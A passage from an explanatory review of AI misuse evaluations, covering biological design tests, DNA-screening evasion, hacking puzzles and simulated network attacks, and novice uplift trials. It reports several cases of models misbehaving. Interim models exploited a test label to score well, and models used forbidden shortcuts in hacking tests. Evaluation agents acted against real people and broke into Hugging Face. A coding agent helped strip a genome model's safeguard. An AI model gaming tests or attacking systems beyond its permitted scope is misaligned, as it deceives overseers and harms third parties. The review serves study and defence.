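|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How single changes affect the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which viral proteins can use which animal receptors to enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

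None of the scores reached the level of concern. On the first task, Astra did no better than its predecessor, although it scored almost twice as high as a simple method using an older protein model. OpenAI chose the levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The levels are therefore judgements about where danger might begin, and the company expects to change them. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for the problems a weapons designer would face.

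OpenAI replaced two earlier design tests because a model could do well on them for the wrong reasons. One gave the model five candidate proteins without revealing that exactly one would bind to the target. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The other test scored DNA designs against the predictions of an existing AI model, so a model could have raised its score by copying the existing model's mistakes.

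Anthropic's results look more impressive. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gives a problem to job candidates and other leading specialists in machine learning for biology, and 57 people have attempted it since 2018. They receive RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but aren't told what the score means. They must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1's average result beat 75% of the people at design and 90% at prediction, and its best attempt at prediction beat everyone.

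The two companies' findings are compatible. The RNA problem has a clear goal and comes with measurements, so the model only has to find the pattern. A team developing a new weapon would have to decide what to make and which experiments to run, usually without a quick way to check the answer. In such work, specialists told Anthropic, the model rarely had a new idea and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, has some of the same faults. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model overestimates the novelty of small variations on existing work. No plan that experts had produced in Anthropic's exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

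Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a model that could. Anthropic has not said what score would change its conclusion, and the improvements between models have been small enough that no single release stands out.

Data may limit design tools more than computing power does. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, GovAI, 2026) estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 today. Collecting the protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. A tool that could predict how easily a virus spreads or evades immunity might need data that is just as laborious to collect.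 The experts consulted for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) fear that data linking viral genes to such traits would make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict access to the most sensitive new datasets.

Most existing design tools are open to anyone. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about 14% of the leading tools are both risky and open. The sample may be small. Eight tools out of 13 would give 61.5%, and with a sample of that size, reclassifying one tool would move the figure by almost eight points. "High potential" is an assessor's rating of what a tool could contribute, whether or not anyone has misused it.

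The finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have safeguards concerns a different, broader group. Many of those tools probably need none, because they do things like predict how a drug binds to a human protein. The share of high-risk tools without safeguards would be a more useful figure. Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5% of releases, so in most cases nobody has checked whether a new tool is high-risk.

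### Coding agents that operate the tools

Coding agents are LLMs that write and run software over many steps. They can run design tools for beginners and let experts try far more designs than before. Righetti and colleagues argue that this undermines Sandbrink's distinction between LLMs and design tools.

Agents can also alter the tools. The developers of some open-weight genome models left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, hoping this would make the models of little use for designing such viruses. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly undid such a safeguard over a weekend, for about $760, using Anthropic's coding agent, which never refused.

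The experiment was a demonstration and had no comparison group. A biosecurity expert had earlier spent several weeks on similar work, but Lukosiute could use code published since then, so the agent accounted for only part of the time saved. The altered model improved clearly on the viruses it had been trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. The team thought the altered model most likely posed a low risk, since better public models already existed. They worry that the same safeguard would be just as weak on a more capable tool.

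Agents might also build new tools. Three graduate students created Boltz-1, an open tool about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, which is much less work than a frontier LLM takes. SecureBio tests whether agents can reproduce biological AI models from the papers that describe them. On six tasks, a version of Astra with fewer refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for the previous model. Reproducing a known tool is easier than inventing one, and a new tool may need data that don't exist, which faster programming can't provide.

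Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological tools to verify users' identities, and LLM companies to test whether their agents will modify dangerous tools. They also recommend safeguards where a digital design becomes physical material, because better coding is less helpful to an attacker trying to get around them.

### Screening DNA orders

The main such measure is DNA-order screening. Researchers commonly order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. This comparison relies on sequence similarity, but AI design tools can propose proteins with altered sequences that may keep their function.

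In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the software used to screen DNA orders missed many of the new versions. They worked with the software's makers to fix it before publishing. The updated programs caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions that seemed likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so how many would have worked is unknown. The repair also shows that defenders can use AI to find such gaps before attackers do, but it helps only if DNA companies screen their orders and install the update.

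LLMs have had mixed results on a related test from SecureBio, which asks for DNA fragments that would pass screening and still assemble into something functional. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. All the models Anthropic compared did well on avoiding detection and differed mainly on whether the fragments would fit together properly. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. In OpenAI's evaluation, a version of Astra with fewer refusals gave the first answer that SecureBio had ever awarded full marks, but expert reviewers doubted its efficiency and reliability. AI can evidently help with the work done on a computer, but these tests provide little evidence about the physical work.

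### Chemical design

In the most famous experiment in this field, reported in 2022, Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company had their software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be as toxic. The company made none of them. The software was a specialised design tool that predated ChatGPT, so the idea that AI could propose poisons is older than the current concern about chatbots.

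Finding toxic molecules was never the main obstacle for chemical attackers. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s. An attacker also has to obtain ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned and spread it effectively, and the 2022 experiment tested none of those steps.

Developers publish much less about chemistry than about biology. OpenAI puts the two in one category and uses its biological tests to judge both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. These ratings are too few and too far apart for an average to be meaningful. The public evidence on how much current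 models add to the risk from chemical weapons is therefore too limited to rank that risk separately.

### The decisions to add safeguards in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included tests of virology, planning and DNA-order screening. The company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training, so it applied stricter protections. OpenAI did much the same with an agent that could browse the web and use a computer. Its *ChatGPT agent* system card said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

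A study can fail to rule out uplift without finding any. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 20 novices, suppose six succeed with AI and four without. AI would appear to raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 37. The trial would not show that AI helps, but it also would not rule out that AI doubles the success rate, and a company worried about a pandemic might reasonably act on that possibility.

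The decisions in 2025 are therefore evidence of how the companies weigh inconveniencing legitimate scientists with unnecessary safeguards against leaving out safeguards whose absence might contribute to mass death. One can accept this reasoning and still doubt that the models gave novices any real help. The three announcements are also not independent findings, since the companies used similar tests and faced the same shortage of laboratory trials.

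More than a year later, the companies' wording had barely changed. OpenAI still treated Astra as high-risk in biology as a precaution, after the model passed the expert mark on three of the four troubleshooting tests. The company said further laboratory studies might reverse that conclusion. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for helping people make known weapons. Better scores have made uplift harder to dismiss, but further gains on a written test where models already beat most virologists can't settle the question.

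Meanwhile, safeguards have become a greater obstacle to legitimate research. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Claude Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the weaker Opus 5 instead. To address this, the company offers two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

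Safeguards also vary in quality. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models, which combined safety training with separate filters, refused more than 90% of high-risk questions.

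## Tests of AI systems in hacking

A model's hacking skills are much easier to test than its biology skills, because a tester can have it attack a real program or an imitation of a company's network and see whether it gets in. A model that passes has already hacked something, so the main uncertainty is whether it could still get in when a system's owner is trying to stop it.

The simplest tests are puzzles. Others use real software or simulated company networks, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

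### Puzzles

In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the competitor breaks into a small, purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each puzzle tests one or two skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The puzzles vary widely in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a 2025 contest at high-school level but solved none of the puzzles in a professional one.

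The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 95 of these puzzles at four difficulty levels, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well.

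AISI also uses puzzles to track how quickly models improve. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then calculates how long a puzzle can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the limit was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, 16 minutes would become about an hour and a half after one year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it went far beyond an hour and a half, solving all six of AISI's longest puzzles, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

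Six puzzles are too few to establish a new growth rate, and none of AISI's puzzles is longer than 12 hours, so they can't show where the model would start to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length for them. The earlier trend is more reliable, because the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

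Scores can also be too high because models break the rules. The Decoder reports that in another AISI study, all five models tried forbidden shortcuts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A tester who misses these runs will overestimate how well a model can solve the puzzle as intended. But real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules, so some of these shortcuts might be useful in a crime.

### Flaws in real software

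Real programs are far larger than puzzles, and a competitor can't be sure they contain a flaw. The best-known result comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. Bengio and colleagues write that one AI agent found 77% of the flaws, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams.

Both parts of that statement are wrong. DARPA first reported that AI systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%. Seven teams' systems together found the 54 flaws, so no single agent found 77%. The ranking must come from a different contest, because this one had only 42 entrants, all building automated systems.

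*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final worked. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for LLM use. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. To keep the LLMs from simply remembering the answers, the organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones.

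To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. That is well short of taking control of a computer. The systems could also read the source code, which attackers often cannot. Bengio and colleagues warn that results with source code don't reliably carry over to targets whose code is unavailable.

Even so, the systems had improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found only 37% of the planted flaws. In the final they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the average cost per task was about $152.

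The security company Irregular now runs a harder test, FrontierCyber, on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal, such as running its own code on the target, and may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

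| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty don't match how hard the challenges are for models. The flaws the models found are more persuasive than the percentages. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, was less serious than it sounds, because Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to get through. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the software makers.

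Testing models on recent flaws also makes it less likely that they have memorised the answers. Astra scored 100% on an older hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap may be partly because Astra had memorised explanations of the old flaws that people published online, or the new flaws may be harder.

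### Whole attacks on simulated networks

An intruder who finds one flaw still has to move from computer to computer, collect passwords and recover from mistakes. AISI tests whether models can do this on their own in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32.

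| Simulated network | Design | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak defences, planted route | Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak defences, planted route | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak defences, planted route | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak defences, industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
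| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newest and most striking results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a test range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way through its earlier ranges but left none in this one. The models found their own, testing hypotheses and building tools as they went.

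Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this one network. If the true rate were 78%, a perfect score would happen only about one time in 20. The attacks were also cheap, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

OpenAI's safety policy calls its highest level of concern "Critical". OpenAI says a model reaches this level in hacking if it can find and exploit serious zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a whole new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be right, because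 Zero Energy followed many good security practices but had nobody defending it.

### From the test to a real attack

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders or responding to alarms. In AISI's earlier ranges, a model could set off any number of alerts without penalty, but a single alert might end an attack on a real company. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of getting the intruder caught (an invented figure), only about 19% of otherwise perfect attacks would reach the end.

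Some evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at staying hidden than at other hacking skills. On Irregular's separate set of evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was clearly better at nearly everything else. However, a fast attacker may have less need to hide. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a similar attack could start after staff went home and finish before they returned.

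The models also had an advantage, because a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They started much like an attacker who is already inside the network but has no password. The test is therefore better evidence of their ability to move around inside a network than of their ability to get into one. This limitation matters less for criminals who can buy stolen logins.

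The models also did not have to choose a victim. A real criminal has to find an organisation that is vulnerable and worth attacking, and then make money from the break-in. But being able to choose also helps the criminal, who can ignore a company as well protected as Zero Energy and look for one that has not installed updates for years. A model that fails against the best-protected targets could still do a lot of damage to hospitals, schools and small firms.

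AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public should not be able to get the same help from the released versions. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards is the relevant one because users can remove the safeguards.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have sometimes got better hacking results from a model than its developer did, by giving it better supporting software. More computing power also helps. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI considers the Zero Energy results a lower bound on what models can do.

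Safety precautions also make the tests less realistic. A real attacker would have internet access, but the models tested on Zero Energy had none. AISI had once given its agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

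During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as a complete attack on a real company's network. The incident showed that hacking ability carries over from simulations to real systems, although it was not a case of human misuse.

A hacking test is much closer to a real crime than a biology test is, because the model does the technical work itself. The main remaining uncertainties are how well the target's defenders would respond and who would want to attack it.

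### Whether defenders gain first

A company that uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own software has two advantages over an outside attacker: it has the source code and doesn't need to hide. DARPA designed its competition to encourage this use, awarding three to six points for a working fix and only one or two for proving that a flaw existed. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a fix.

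However, defenders have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. The seven systems together fixed 43 of the 63 planted flaws, leaving 20 open.

Good tools may also be slow to reach the people who need them. All seven teams made their systems freely available, but by March 2026 almost nobody else could use them, because each one depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had set up for the competition and that no longer exists. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it then found 10 unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. Bengio and colleagues add that a criminal can tolerate an unreliable tool, but a power company needs to know that an AI security tool won't break anything, and there is no standard way to check.

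AI companies try to compensate by giving defenders access first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI similarly lets approved security professionals use a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking benchmarks. Those results count against treating Mythos as unique, but they don't make its hacking ability less dangerous.

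This head start lasts until an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers tests of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new ranges, although neither could complete AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months.

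That is slightly longer than the four months that the median respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey thought would reduce the risk from worms. The benefit depends on how defenders use the time. Large software makers with early access probably benefit before most criminals do. A small business with no security staff benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates.

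### One method for several kinds of misuse

Most evaluators design separate tests for each kind of misuse and report the results on unrelated scales. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has tried to use a common scale. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. No model reached the red zone for any risk, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking.

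For the newest edition, from February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They repeated the hacking and persuasion tests with harder tasks but did not repeat the biological tests. In the hacking puzzles, models quickly solved easy and moderate tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered when their first approach didn't work. These findings were out of date within months because the team stopped adding models in January, before Mythos Preview came out.

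The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. However, the new test measured how far one AI model could shift another's opinions, and people may be easier or harder to persuade than models. The biological tests in the first edition relied on questions about hazardous knowledge and faulty laboratory protocols, while the hacking tests required models to break into systems.

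A model in the yellow zone for persuasion and a model in the yellow zone for biology have each passed a warning level that the laboratory chose for that field. The colours don't measure how many people would misuse each ability or how much harm each success would cause, so they can't be used to compare the risk of biological weapons with that of hacking or manipulation.

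## Trials of whether AI helps people do biology

LLMs beat most virologists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but an attacker would have to use the answers to produce living material. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do this. The earliest studies assessed only written plans, but a few more recent ones have tested novices in a laboratory.

### Plans on paper

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, asked twelve teams of three to plan an imaginary attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two LLMs. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The models sometimes refused to answer, so the result partly reflects their safeguards.

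OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 in early 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Later that year Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They judged the existing studies immature and often speculative, and saw no sign that the models of the time posed an immediate risk. Their criticism of the methods applies equally to reassuring and alarming studies. Scores for written plans also depend on judges guessing whether the plans would work.

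Few companies have run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as having run one, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older study. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a version of Claude without safeguards.

### Novices in the laboratory

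*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet.

Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical test then found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the task easier for both groups. The team's observations may be more useful than the scores. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the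 chatbot repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none.

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with help from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to METR (2026), the trial tested whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

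The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

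Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

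Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What nine completions can show

These numbers are too small to conclude much from. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the group without AI. The team had planned for about 14 completions without AI and 31 with it, but the work was much harder than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

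If AI doubled the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the completion rate would rise from about 7% to 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the completion rate to about 17%, the trial would detect the effect roughly 75% of the time.

The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

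Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with AI completed the workflow, because the model uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others, and the AI group did better elsewhere. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

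Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect and reports signs of a modest one. That seems fair for the models and participants tested. Based on the completion counts alone, the true effect on the core workflow could plausibly range from a 10-percentage-point fall in the completion rate to a 7-point rise. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier estimated the harm from a hypothetical AI system that made another 10% of science and engineering graduates capable of engineering a virus. The chatbots of mid-2025 probably could not do that, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn.

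In the internet group, about one novice in 15 completed the core workflow with no teacher and no AI. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let people do the tasks separately instead of carrying their own product from one to the next, so the result does not mean that one novice in 15 could make a dangerous virus. Still, any estimate of what AI adds has to start from this baseline, not from zero.

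### Why the chatbots helped so little

Participants did use the chatbots, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

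One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, used the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks to show how much this mattered in the DNA task.

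Sixty people in that group got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task, and 12 succeeded. According to their notebooks, only 29 of the 60 had an approach in their final attempts that could have worked. Another 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA, and four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. The original records listed 56 people as having requested the correct materials, which made it look as if 44 had known what to do but failed in the lab work. In fact, many people had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones.

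| People in the AI group, DNA task | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve of 29 people succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original records implied. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were attempting something that could not have worked however skilled they were at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of these 31 might have failed at the bench even with the right plan. Some participants also asked poor questions, so the chatbots may not be wholly responsible for the failures.

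Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The newer models recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and handled badly written questions better. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, and it covers only one of the three tasks in the core workflow. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as evidence about the models of late 2026.

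### Tasks on a computer

AI helps novices far more with work that needs no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with no training in biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

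AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The team also reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of success rates. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. The two measures differ more when success is common. If AI raised a success rate from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4, but people would succeed only 1.6 times as often.

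On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22% for virologists. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with access to AI averaged 25%. Some of the measured uplift therefore comes from people passing on a model's answer, and they did not always pass on the right one. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the work by hand as well as get an answer from the model, so this study is compatible with the Active Site result.

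AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology exercise in which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed AI's main advantage, which was finding the right information. Missing instructions and refusals by some models also affected the exercise.

Zhang and colleagues add that 89.6% of the people with AI did not mention any trouble with safeguards. Some of them may have had trouble without mentioning it, and the finding predates some of the stricter filters that companies now use.

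### Trials with trained scientists

Trials with novices are a poor guide to how much AI might help someone who already knows biology. Anthropic has run several trials with such people, none of which involved lab work. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for making a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

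| Source of the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

According to Anthropic, the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, either of which would have made it fail. The groups were also small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. That may help explain why Opus 4.5 appears to beat Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists seem to have caught few of its mistakes.

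In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans. Anthropic then tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. Team members said the model helped them a good deal, but Anthropic reports that every plan still had critical gaps. A parallel exercise on new chemical weapons compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better, but a comparison group of three is very small.

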